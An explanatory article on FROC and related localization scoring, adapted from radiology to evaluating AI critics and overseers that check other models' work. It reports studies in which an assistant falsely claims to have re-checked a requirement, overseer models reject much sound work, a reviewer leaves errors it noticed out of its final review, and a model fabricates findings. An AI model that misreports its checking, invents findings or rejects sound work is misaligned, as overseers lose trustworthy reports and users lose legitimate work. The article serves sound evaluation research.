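# Free-response ROC and localization scoring for evaluating AI critiques

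## What free-response scoring measures and where it came from

Free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) analysis scores people or machines that search for an unknown number of targets and report where each one is. It began in hearing research and moved to radiology, where a doctor reading a mammogram may find one tumour, several or none, and may also mistakenly mark healthy tissue. A person or AI model reviewing a computer program, an essay or a proof has much the same task, and developers now use AI reviewers to check the work of other models. Measuring how good a reviewer is requires counting both the errors it finds and the sound passages it wrongly flags.

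### A program with two bugs

Counting either of those requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to put them there. Suppose a researcher takes a working 60-line program that totals a shop's invoices and breaks it in two places. On line 12 the loop now stops one item early. On line 31 the program subtracts the discount twice. The program is the *output*, meaning the piece of work under review, and each bug is a *planted error*. The researcher hands the program to a *critic* (a person, a model, or a person working with a model's help) and asks for a comment on every suspected bug, with a line number and a confidence from 0 to 100. Three comments come back:

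- Line 12, confidence 90: the loop skips the last item.
- Line 20, confidence 60: the division fails on an empty list. (It doesn't, because an earlier line deals with empty lists.)
- Line 47, confidence 25: the rounding loses a cent. (It doesn't.)

Each comment is a *flag*, and the confidence attached to it is its *rating*. The flag on line 12 is a *hit*, and the flags on lines 20 and 47 are *false flags*. The critic missed the planted error on line 31, so it found one of the two planted errors. A real study would repeat this over many programs and include some *clean outputs*, which contain no planted error, to measure how often the critic flags them.

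The count depends on the rating cutoff. If the researcher ignores every flag rated below 50, the critic has one hit and one false flag. With a cutoff of 80, it has one hit and no false flags, which looks better even though neither the critic nor the program has changed. A score at any single cutoff therefore reflects both how well the critic tells bugs from sound code and how readily it flags code.

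### The ROC curve

Perception researchers had trouble with listeners who said "yes, I heard it" too freely. One early remedy was a formula to correct for guessing. According to a volume from the National Academies, researchers rejected the model behind this formula after testing it, and the formula fails to separate sensitivity from a bias towards one answer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates the two by showing performance at every cutoff.

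Suppose the critic ignores locations and gives each output, here a program, a single rating for how likely it is to contain a bug. Every output rated at or above a chosen cutoff gets a "flawed" verdict. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed outputs that get this verdict, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean outputs that do. Medical writers call these the true-positive rate (or sensitivity) and the false-positive rate. As the cutoff falls, both rates rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cutoff.

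Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a worked example. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 with disease and 58 without, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only "definitely abnormal" counts as positive, the reader correctly identifies 33 of the 51 diseased patients (65%) and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 others (3%). If "probably abnormal" also counts, the figures rise to 44 (86%) and 13 (22%). Including "questionable" as well adds two more diseased patients and six more false alarms.

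The usual summary of such a curve is the area under it, which is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1.0 for a perfect one. The area estimates the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen normal one. Hanley and McNeil stress that this holds whatever the shape of the two distributions of ratings. Here, pairing each of the 51 diseased patients with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The reader earns a point for each pair in which the diseased patient has the higher rating and half a point for each tie, for a total of 2,642. Dividing 2,642 by 2,958 gives 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points.

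### Two mistakes that cancel

A second critic might read the same invoice program, miss both bugs, and return only the complaint about the division on line 20, with a confidence of 90. If the researcher asks each critic for one rating of the whole program, both will presumably answer about 90. The program is flawed and both critics called it flawed, so they earn the same credit, though only the first found a bug.

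The radiologist's version of this fault drew the field's attention to location. Dev Chakraborty, the medical physicist who developed much of the method, describes it in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* (2013). A reader overlooks the cancer and marks healthy tissue elsewhere on the same image. Those are two mistakes, a miss and a false mark, but in ROC analysis they "cancel", and the image counts as a perfect true positive even though the reader was right for the wrong reason. Location also matters in practice, because a surgeon needs to know where to cut. Likewise, a programmer who trusts the second critic will rewrite a line that worked and ship both bugs.

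ROC analysis penalizes careless critics to some extent. A critic that often raises false alarms will raise them on clean programs too, which increases the false-alarm rate and lowers the area under the curve. But the critic still gets undeserved credit when it flags a flawed output by pointing to the wrong place. Chakraborty treats this mainly as a loss of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. Chakraborty's online textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* compares experts, who tend to get their true positives by pointing to the right place, with non-experts, who get some of theirs by pointing to the wrong one. ROC data don't distinguish between these two kinds of true positive, so the difference between the groups is harder to detect, and a study needs more readers and cases to detect it. The loss of power can be large. In an example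 from *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008), the ROC method had 24% power, while JAFROC, a method that uses location, had 41%.

None of this applies when the fault has no specific location. Chakraborty's example is diffuse interstitial lung disease, which by definition spreads through both lungs, so a single rating per patient loses nothing essential. An answer to the wrong question is a comparable case in critique because the mistake isn't in any one sentence.

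### Tones, holes and nodules

The term "free response" comes from a hearing experiment. Egan and colleagues (1961), in *Operating Characteristics, Signal Detectability and the Method of Free Response*, played listeners two-minute stretches of noise in which a weak tone sounded several times at random moments. The listeners didn't know when the tones would come or how many there would be, and they pressed a key whenever they thought they heard one. To divide the key presses into hits and false alarms, the experimenters built a model that linked the rate of pressing to the rates of each. They told listeners to be stricter in some sessions and more lenient in others, rather than asking for confidence ratings. In 1969 Harold Miller, also working with tones, introduced the FROC curve to show performance in this kind of task.

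Philip Bunch and colleagues brought the idea to radiology in 1977 and 1978, replacing the stretch of noise with an X-ray film and the tones with small drilled holes. The first free-response study in imaging was therefore a planted-error study. Bunch's group described the cancelling problem and several other ambiguities in applying ROC scoring to a localization task. They also showed that, under certain assumptions, one can derive ROC points from free-response data. In 1986, Chakraborty and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham applied the method to a clinical question, also using simulated lesions, when they compared a prototype digital chest-imaging device with a conventional one.

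The statistical methods took longer to develop. In an ordinary ROC study every case yields one rating, but a free-response reader may leave two marks on one image and none on the next, and that number varies with the reader, the image and the equipment. Bunch's group had no way to fit a curve to such data and drew theirs by hand. Chakraborty did the same in 1986, according to the chapter *The FROC paradigm*. Chakraborty (1989), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) data*, supplied a fitting program and blamed the lack of one for the method's slow uptake. But the program's model implied that a reader who kept lowering the threshold for reporting would keep adding marks without limit, whereas the curves from real readers stop at a finite number of false marks.

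The FROC curve's horizontal axis is the number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. With 35 false marks on 21 cases, for example, the curve ends at about 1.7. The alternative FROC, or AFROC, replaces that number with the share of normal cases that have at least one false mark. That share cannot exceed 1, so the whole plot fits in a unit square, as an ROC curve does. Chakraborty named the AFROC in 1989, though a figure by Bunch's group had anticipated it. In *Free-response methodology* (1990), Chakraborty and Winter proposed the area under the AFROC curve as the natural index of performance. Chakraborty reports in *Empirical plots*, another textbook chapter, that a colleague, Richard Swensson, disliked the word "alternative". Chakraborty admits there that a more meaningful name might have been better if anyone had known in 1989 how important the plot would become.

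In 2004, Chakraborty and Berbaum added the missing significance test with jackknife AFROC, or JAFROC, which leaves out one case at a time to estimate how much the area under the curve depends on the cases in the study. The same paper introduced weights, so that a dangerous lesion can count for more than a minor one. Radiologists have since used the method to evaluate AI. For example, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* includes a JAFROC score and the ordinary ROC area among its measures.

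### The terms, and two to avoid

Radiology's vocabulary carries over to critique almost word for word.

| Radiology | Critique study | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Output | One piece of work under review |
| Diseased case | Flawed output | An output with at least one planted error |
| Non-diseased case | Clean output | An output with no planted error |
| Lesion | Planted error | A flaw inserted on purpose at a known place |
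| Reader, observer | Critic | Whoever looks for errors: a person, a model, or a person helped by a model |
| Mark | Flag | One reported error with its location |
| Rating | Rating | The critic's confidence that a given flag marks a real error |
| Proximity criterion, acceptance radius | Matching rule | The rule that decides whether a flag is close enough to a planted error to count |
| Lesion localization (LL) | Hit | A flag that matches a planted error |
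| Non-lesion localization (NL) | False flag | A flag that matches no planted error, on a clean or a flawed output |
| Reporting threshold | Reporting threshold | The confidence below which a critic stays silent about a suspicion |
| FROC curve | FROC curve | The fraction of planted errors hit, against false flags per output, as the rating cutoff falls |
| AFROC curve | AFROC curve | The fraction of planted errors hit, against the fraction of clean outputs with at least one false flag |
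| wAFROC | wAFROC | The AFROC with error weights that sum to one within each flawed output, so that every flawed output counts equally |
| Inferred ROC | Inferred ROC | The ROC curve that results from giving each output the rating of its highest-rated flag |
| Figure of merit | Figure of merit | The single number, usually an area under a curve, that serves to compare critics |
| JAFROC | JAFROC | A significance test on an AFROC-type area, made by leaving out one case at a time |

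The table deliberately omits "true positive" and "false positive". Bunch's group used both terms for individual marks, and many authors still do, but Chakraborty strongly discourages it. In ROC analysis the terms describe a verdict on a whole case, so a false positive can occur only on a case without disease, while a false flag can occur on any case. In the invoice example, the critic's verdict on the program is a true positive, yet two of the three flags behind it would be "false positives" if the term applied to marks. Someone who reads "two false positives" in a results table can't tell whether the critic judged two clean programs faulty or raised two false flags on a faulty one. "Hit rate" is ambiguous in the same way because a hit is now a single flag, so "true-positive rate" is the safer name for the rate over whole outputs.

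The borrowed words also suggest a false-positive rate for flags, which nobody can compute. The false-positive rate for whole outputs is divided by the number of clean outputs, but flags have no equivalent denominator. A researcher can count the planted errors that the critic missed, because the researcher knows they are there. But if the critic considered line 38, decided it was fine and said nothing, the list of flags does not record that decision. Counting each of the program's unflagged lines as a correct rejection would not solve this. Chakraborty objects to the equivalent method in radiology, dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion, partly because readers do not spread their attention evenly over an image. The FROC curve avoids the need for this denominator by counting false flags per output.

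## Choosing how critics report errors: a verdict, one location, fixed segments or free flags

The critic in the invoice example could raise any number of flags, each with its own rating. If a researcher had asked for one overall verdict instead, nobody could tell which bug the critic had found. Radiology has four response formats, and *The FROC paradigm* applies all four to one mammogram. In an ROC study the reader gives the whole image a single rating, and in an FROC study the reader marks and rates any number of suspicious places. The other two formats fall between these. In a localization ROC (LROC) study the reader gives one rating and marks the most suspicious place. In a region-of-interest (ROI) study the researcher divides the image into regions beforehand, and the reader rates each region.

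### The invoice program in four formats

The bugs are on lines 12 and 31, and the critic flagged lines 12, 20 and 47. For the ROI format, suppose the researcher divides the 60 lines into six blocks of ten. The critic must now rate the block containing line 31, a line it didn't flag before, and it gives that block a 10.

| Format | The critic's answer | Score | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
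| One verdict (ROC) | 90 | A correct "flawed" verdict | All locations |
| One location (LROC) | 90, line 12 | A correct verdict with a correct location | The missed bug on line 31 and both false flags |
| Fixed segments (ROI) | 0, 90, 0, 10, 25, 0 | At a cutoff of 20, one of two flawed blocks and one of four clean blocks flagged | Positions within a block, including the false flag on line 20 |
| Free flags (FROC) | Line 12 at 90, line 20 at 60, line 47 at 25 | One of two planted errors hit, two false flags | The slight doubt about lines 31 to 40 |

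The critic that wrongly flagged only line 20, with a confidence of 90, gets full credit for its verdict. The LROC format records a wrong location, and the FROC format records one false flag and no hits. In the ROI format, the result depends on where the researcher drew the segment boundaries. Line 20 is in the same block as the bug on line 12, so the block gets a 90 and the critic earns credit for a bug it did not flag. If a boundary had fallen after line 15, the critic would have earned no credit. Coarse segments let a miss and a false flag cancel out, as whole-output verdicts do.

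### One verdict

An accept-or-reject judgment is the ROC format with a two-point scale. It gives only one point on the ROC curve, so a researcher who wants the rest must also ask for a confidence rating. The format suits faults with no particular location and decisions that depend only on the verdict, such as whether to release an answer or send it back.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this format to study AI overseers, which are language models that approve or reject another model's work. They built 19 tasks from Yelp restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a modest price, good food and good service. The sound recommendation meets all three requirements, while the flawed one is for a restaurant in too high a price tier, where a customer complains about an $80 meal in a review shown on the screen. Every flawed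 recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer could always see the review that showed the error.

The researchers varied how the assistant described its own checking of these recommendations. There were four versions: no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, and the detailed walk plus a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. On flawed recommendations that claim was false, and it concerned the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. The researchers also varied whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. Five overseers (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B) each judged every combination three times, for 5 × 19 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

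Chen and colleagues summarize the verdicts with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of flawed recommendations that an overseer rejects, *F* the share of sound ones that it rejects, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which grows as the overseer separates flawed from sound work better. The criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which becomes more negative as the overseer rejects more readily. The researchers also applied a standard correction for rates near 0 or 1. These are the pooled results without restaurant labels:

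| Account of checking | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claimed re-check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made overseers reject more good work, whereas the study's worry had been that a confident account would lead them to approve bad work. Their ability to tell good from bad hardly changed. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a false alarm, meaning the rejection of good work, by 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.63). The effect varied widely between models. From no account to the fullest one, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, MiniMax's from 53% to 75% and Gemma's from 37% to 58%. The two Claude models' rates rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and their trends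 were compatible with no effect.

Restaurant labels cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third, and with the fullest account they lowered Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. The overseers' stated reasons suggest that labels helped by making clear which restaurant each review described. In about 60% of false alarms without labels, the overseer complained that it couldn't tell, and this complaint disappeared when labels were added. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met.

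Chen and colleagues count the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a "hit", whatever the reason. A hit is a *right-reason hit* only if the overseer names the requirement that the recommendation broke. This is a check on location, with requirements in place of line numbers. Of all hits, 98.1% were right-reason hits, and the share stayed between 97.5% and 98.4% whichever account the overseer saw. Overseers rejected between 99.3% and 100% of flawed recommendations (this range counts trials with and without labels), so they rejected roughly 98% for the right reason, about two percentage points below the overall rejection rate.

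So in this study, critics almost never reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. But the task was extremely favourable to verdict-only scoring, because there were few requirements to choose from, only one was broken, and the evidence was on the screen. A critic judging a 60-line program with two bugs has many more ways to be right for the wrong reason. The researchers leave errors with hidden evidence to future work.

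The overseers also gave confidence ratings from 0 to 100, which could in principle trace a full ROC curve. For Qwen they would add little, because its confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. Gemma's confidence fell by 15.7 points in the same comparison.

### One location

The LROC format dates from the 1970s. In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) pointed out that requiring the correct location for credit can change a reader's true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate. They proposed a model that predicts this stricter true-positive rate from an ordinary ROC curve, and their experiments confirmed its predictions. In *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, Swensson (1996) developed a general model of the task, in which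 the rating and the chosen location both come from the most suspicious finding on the image.

The format is still in use. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, Lin and Gifford (2026) had four volunteers rate simulated scans and mark a position on each. A strict LROC study requires exactly one mark on every case, even if the reader sees nothing suspicious. Every case then yields one rating and one location, so the analyst avoids the varying number of marks that long slowed the development of free-response statistics.

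An LROC curve plots the share of flawed outputs that the critic both calls flawed and locates correctly against the share of clean outputs that it calls flawed. Unlike an ROC curve, it needn't reach the top of the plot, because a critic that calls every output flawed still gets credit only where its location is right. A critic whose ratings are random and whose location is right with probability *p* has an expected area under the curve of *p*/2. With one bug and ten equally likely locations, that is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for random ratings under ROC.

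The closest AI counterpart is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Experts marked the earliest error in each solution, and the critic must return the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. Medical imaging has tasks with the same structure. In *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* (2026), the observer must decide that a lesion is absent or place it at one of four preset sites.

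In ProcessBench, critics report the earliest error rather than the most suspicious one, as in LROC, and give no rating, so each critic's results amount to one point on an LROC curve. On the benchmark's hardest problems, OpenAI's o1-mini located the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions and passed 91.7% of correct ones, which puts its point at a height of 0.748 and a false-positive rate of 0.083. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / (74.8 + 91.7) = 82.4, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall.

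Across the whole benchmark, o1-mini averaged 87.9 in 2024 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. o1-mini still leads the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026), where the paper's own 14-billion-parameter model scores 75.8. But the general-purpose models in that comparison are all old, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models can do.

The combined score gives no credit to a critic that answers −1 on a flawed solution or to one that names the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report these failures separately. Without access to the later steps of a solution, their step-checking model located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. An accept-or-reject score would have given it 86.8%. That gap of nearly 38 points, compared with two in the restaurant study, is a stronger reason not to infer from correct verdicts that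 a critic found the errors. With access to the later steps, the model named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues explain that they ask only for the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If one step finds *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the next may apply correct algebra to the wrong number. Lesions don't raise this problem, because a tumour in one part of an image doesn't turn the healthy tissue beside it into disease.

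The rule works poorly when errors are independent, as the two bugs in the invoice program are. A critic that found only the bug on line 31 would score zero, although the bug is real and has nothing to do with line 12. The first visible sign of trouble can also come later than the first error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic problems of increasing depth. A method that checked steps in order scored 99.4% on the shallowest problems and 46.6% on the deepest. Their own method, which also asks whether each step can support the next, scored 98.4% and 56.5%. Its improvement relative to the step-by-step method fits their explanation that errors pass through later steps before becoming visible, though deeper problems are also longer.

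Single-location scores also depend on where errors tend to occur. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects records of AI systems doing scientific work. In the 116 runs that contained an error, always naming the opening step would have located 68.1% of the first errors, compared with about 7% for picking a step at random. The pattern may partly reflect how the researchers set up the runs, but any first-error score should be reported with this kind of baseline.

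Some benchmarks leave out clean outputs. *CatchBench* (2026) includes a test in which models see only failed runs by AI agents and name the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 did best of eleven models, matching the human label 45.2% of the time. The test cut long steps to 1,500 characters, which affected 108 of the 126 runs, so the models may not always have had the evidence they needed. Because the test has no clean runs, the score also can't measure how often a model would report a mistake where there is none.

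Asking the critic for one location is enough when each output has at most one error, or when the user will fix one thing and run the check again. Otherwise, a researcher can sometimes split the output and ask for one location in each part. *Assessment of the Carotid Bodies in Magnetic Resonance*, a study of small organs on both sides of the neck, counted each side as a separate location because LROC assumes one lesion per area. A programmer could likewise give the critic one function at a time.

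### Fixed segments

*The FROC paradigm* credits the region-of-interest (ROI) format mainly to the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski. A researcher who fixes the segments knows how many are clean and can compute an ordinary false-positive rate, which free flags don't allow because they lack that denominator. The format also records weak suspicions. In the textbook's mammogram example, the reader leaves one doubtful spot unmarked in the free-response version, but the same doubt would raise the rating of the region around it.

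The drawback of preset regions is that the researcher does part of the searching, which makes the critic's task easier. Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, gave observers two, four or eight possible locations for a faint target and found that both detection and localization got worse as the number grew. Results from preset regions may therefore overstate how well a critic will do when it has to search unaided.

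In AI research, the counterpart is a label for every step of a solution. The nearest match is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. In the test in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), such a model gives every step a numerical score, much as a radiologist rates every region. The researchers then use a single cutoff to reduce each score to "correct" or "erroneous", which discards the ratings that could have produced a curve. PRMBench, a planted-error benchmark in which a language model inserts errors into correct solutions, also uses step labels. The 14-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues scored 74.6 on it, compared with 66.8 for GPT-4o.

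*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats most directly. Experts judged all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad-level problems. Critics labelled every step, and in a separate run they named the first error directly. The researchers also used the step labels to derive a verdict on each solution and a second answer for where the first error was. The scores below use the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench.

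| Critic | Verdict | Step labels | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.9 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 33.6 |

The models are from 2025, but the differences between columns matter more here than the absolute scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats gpt-oss-120B on verdicts and step labels but loses by eight points when asked directly for the first error. Deriving the first error from step labels shrinks that deficit to two points. So the format can change which critic scores higher, partly because it changes how the critic works. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling every step forces a closer reading, which helps strong models and can hurt weak ones, as it hurt Seed-OSS-36B.

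First-error scores are also lower because the critic must label every step up to and including the first error correctly. If the first error is at the fifth step, a critic that labels each step correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on AI agents that use tools, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, averaged 81.6% on step labels and 65.8% on the first error. The same arithmetic may explain much of that gap.

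Fixed segments give a less reliable denominator when errors spread from one segment to the next. Pandit and colleagues count any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a prompt with the same rule. One early mistake can then make many later steps count as wrong, so the 780 wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* aren't 780 separate mistakes, and a critic that catches one mistake early may get credit for it many times. Fixed segments work best where the material divides naturally, an error in one segment doesn't make the next one wrong, and the eventual user will also review the material segment by segment.

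### Free flags

Written critiques are the AI counterpart of free marks. *ExComm* (2026), for example, has a critic model list every factual error in an AI agent's work, with the step where it arose and the step, if any, where the agent corrected it. This list includes more than a first-error benchmark collects, because it separates mistakes that ruined the result from those the agent repaired. But the list has no ratings, so it gives at most one point on an FROC curve.

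Free flags are the natural choice when an output may contain several errors and the critic shouldn't know how many. They also let a researcher compute most of the simpler scores afterwards. The highest rating serves as the verdict, that flag's location as the LROC answer, and the highest rating within each block as its ROI rating. Some radiology studies have done this. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, readers could mark several lesions, but the analysis used only the highest rating. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* scored the same readings twice, once from confidence alone and once with location.

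Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm*, did this with a program that finds liver tumours. The program found 80.5% of all tumours, with an average of one false mark per eight scans. When they kept only its most suspicious finding in each patient, its LROC area was 0.89. The second analysis lost little because 155 of the 164 patients with an untreated tumour had just one. The same reduction would leave out half the bugs in the invoice program.

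The conversion isn't perfect. A critic that raises no flag leaves no location for an LROC analysis, and every unflagged block gets the same bottom rating, even if the critic had slight doubts about some of them. A critic that knows it may name only one error might also stop searching once it finds one. If the product will ask for a single location, the study should too, at least for part of the test set. For most studies of written critique, though, free flags are better, because a researcher can discard locations later but can't recover them from a verdict.

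## Preparing the outputs and collecting rated flags

A free-flag study needs outputs whose errors the researcher knows, and instructions to rate every flag. Philip Bunch's group met both needs in their drilled-hole experiment, which *The FROC paradigm* treats as a template for later studies.

### Holes in Teflon

Bunch's group drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random places in each of ten Teflon sheets, 5 cm square. They laid a thick block of clear plastic over the sheets to make the holes harder to see. They chose X-ray settings at which observers in preliminary tests found about half the holes, counting even the least confident marks. Each of the six films showed four sheets side by side. The group used one film for training and collected data on the other five. They told observers to expect from 0 to 30 holes per sheet. Observers marked each suspected hole with a felt-tip pen on a transparent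 overlay and rated it from 1 (least likely to be a hole) to 4 (most likely).

| What Bunch's group did | What it achieved | Counterpart in a critique study |
|---|---|---|
| Drilled at random places | Observers couldn't guess where to look | Plant errors throughout the output, not just near the top |
| Took a second, much clearer X-ray of each sheet | A record of the true positions | Keep the original output and a log of every change |
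| Made the holes hard to see | Room for observers to do better or worse | Try the errors out first and replace those that everyone or no one finds |
| Announced 0 to 30 holes | No hint about when to stop looking | Say that an output may contain no errors, one or several |
| Rotated, flipped or replaced sheets between exposures | Observers couldn't rely on memory | Show each person only one version of a program, and start a new session with a model for every output |
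| Reserved one film for training | Practice that didn't affect the results | Keep practice outputs out of the test set |

Sometimes a person has to review the same program twice, for instance with and without an AI assistant. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance on testing detection software, recommends at least four weeks between readings when radiologists read the same case twice.

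A critique study shouldn't copy everything. Every Teflon sheet had at least ten holes, so Bunch's group had no clean cases.

### Clean outputs

Clean outputs are optional for the FROC curve but required for the AFROC curve. The denominator of the AFROC curve's horizontal axis is the number of clean outputs, including those the critic doesn't flag. If a critic flags 6 of 40 clean programs, its false-positive rate is 6/40, or 0.15.

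A few clean outputs give only a very rough estimate of that rate. *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* used five normal cases and seven abnormal ones, so a false mark on one more normal case could raise a reader's rate by 20 percentage points. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested whether five models would wrongly call a correct database query defective. DeepSeek-R1 70B made this mistake 47% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33% and two other models never. With only 15 correct queries, none of the differences between models was statistically significant, and the 95% interval for Claude ran from 15% to 58%.

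Radiology studies usually have more clean cases. A review of reader studies, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of 38 disease-free patients, though the range was 3 to 352 and one study had none. Researchers with too few clean cases can also count false marks on diseased cases, as *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* did with a variant called JAFROC1. *Empirical plots* calls this questionable when clean cases are available, because one case can then count as both a true positive and a false positive. Clean programs are much easier to obtain than healthy patients, so evaluators can avoid the problem by planting errors in only about half the outputs.

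The outputs treated as clean do have to be clean, though. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs from public benchmarks. One benchmark's test code defined its checks but never ran them. Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, then looked for counterexamples to the "correct" programs that the models still rejected, and found defects in 79 more. On the corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The 5.9% had been 20.3% under the original scoring, so much of the apparent over-criticism came from bad labels.

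Any critique study can use this check by having someone read the false flags before counting them. Flawed outputs need the check too, because a critic may find a real bug that nobody planted.

### How many errors to plant

Twenty bugs in a 60-line program would interfere with one another, unlike twenty holes in a sheet of Teflon. An early crash could make the later bugs irrelevant, and a critic could see at a glance that the program was broken. Zero to three bugs is a more sensible range for something the size of the invoice program, provided that no bug hides another.

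The rest of the output should also agree with the planted error. If a comment above line 12 still reads "include the last item", the critic can spot the contradiction without understanding the loop. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) dealt with this by running each altered database query and having the model rewrite its answer from the new results.

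The number of errors should vary across programs. If every flawed program has two bugs, a critic with that information will look until it has two and then stop. Language models can be very sensitive to such hints. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o reported one error in a passage with four language errors when it was given no number. When told there were six, it reported exactly six, including five trivial complaints or non-errors. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from eleven reported errors to two when told there were two. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported only two when told there were five, so not every model follows the hint. These are single cases, but they justify keeping the count out of the prompt.

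Too much variation in error counts is also a problem. The ordinary AFROC weights each error equally, so an output with many errors has more influence on the result. Chakraborty realized how serious this could be when a researcher asked about bone scans, where one patient may have a few lesions and another a hundred. The weights in wAFROC correct for this, but they matter less when error counts fall in a narrow range.

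### How hard the errors should be

Bunch's group aimed for observers to find about half of the holes. In simulations from *The FROC paradigm*, very conspicuous lesions shrink the FROC curve towards the top-left corner, where observers find nearly every lesion and make hardly any false marks. When lesions are almost invisible, the curve stays near the bottom and runs far to the right. In either case, a good critic and a mediocre one can produce nearly the same curve.

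Bugs in short functions are now too easy to detect. The models in Farrag's study accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, and when they rejected one with an explanation, model judges found that the explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time. Errors in research papers are much harder to detect. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best AI reviewer caught 27% of the alterations. The reviewer had recorded some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. Explicitly prompting for doubtful flags might have recovered those.

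An average near 50% can hide large differences between types of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's grader detected 91% of injected faults but accepted all 38 runs in which an AI agent had skipped a laboratory check. Detection also depends on how much material a critic receives at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro looked for contamination planted in documents. It found 50% when given one document at a time and 2.8% when given large batches, where it also reported things that appeared in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Giving critics one output at a time is safer.

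Researchers can raise the difficulty by discarding errors that are too easy. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, uses a model to do this. But if the filtering model is also one of the critics under test, the filtering itself lowers its score. The FDA similarly advises against selecting extra cases by how the device under test performs on them. Critics that won't appear in the final comparison should therefore do the filtering.

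Clean outputs can be too easy as well. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) compared six AI runs that looked for errors in Quran recitation, divided into 348 units. On the 233 clean units, the six runs raised three false flags in total, so each run's AFROC false-positive rate was zero or 0.4%. Yet each run raised 16 to 31 false flags overall, nearly all on units that also contained real mistakes. An FROC curve can show that difference between the runs, but an AFROC curve can't. Clean programs should therefore include sound code that looks suspicious, like the harmless division on line 20 of the invoice program.

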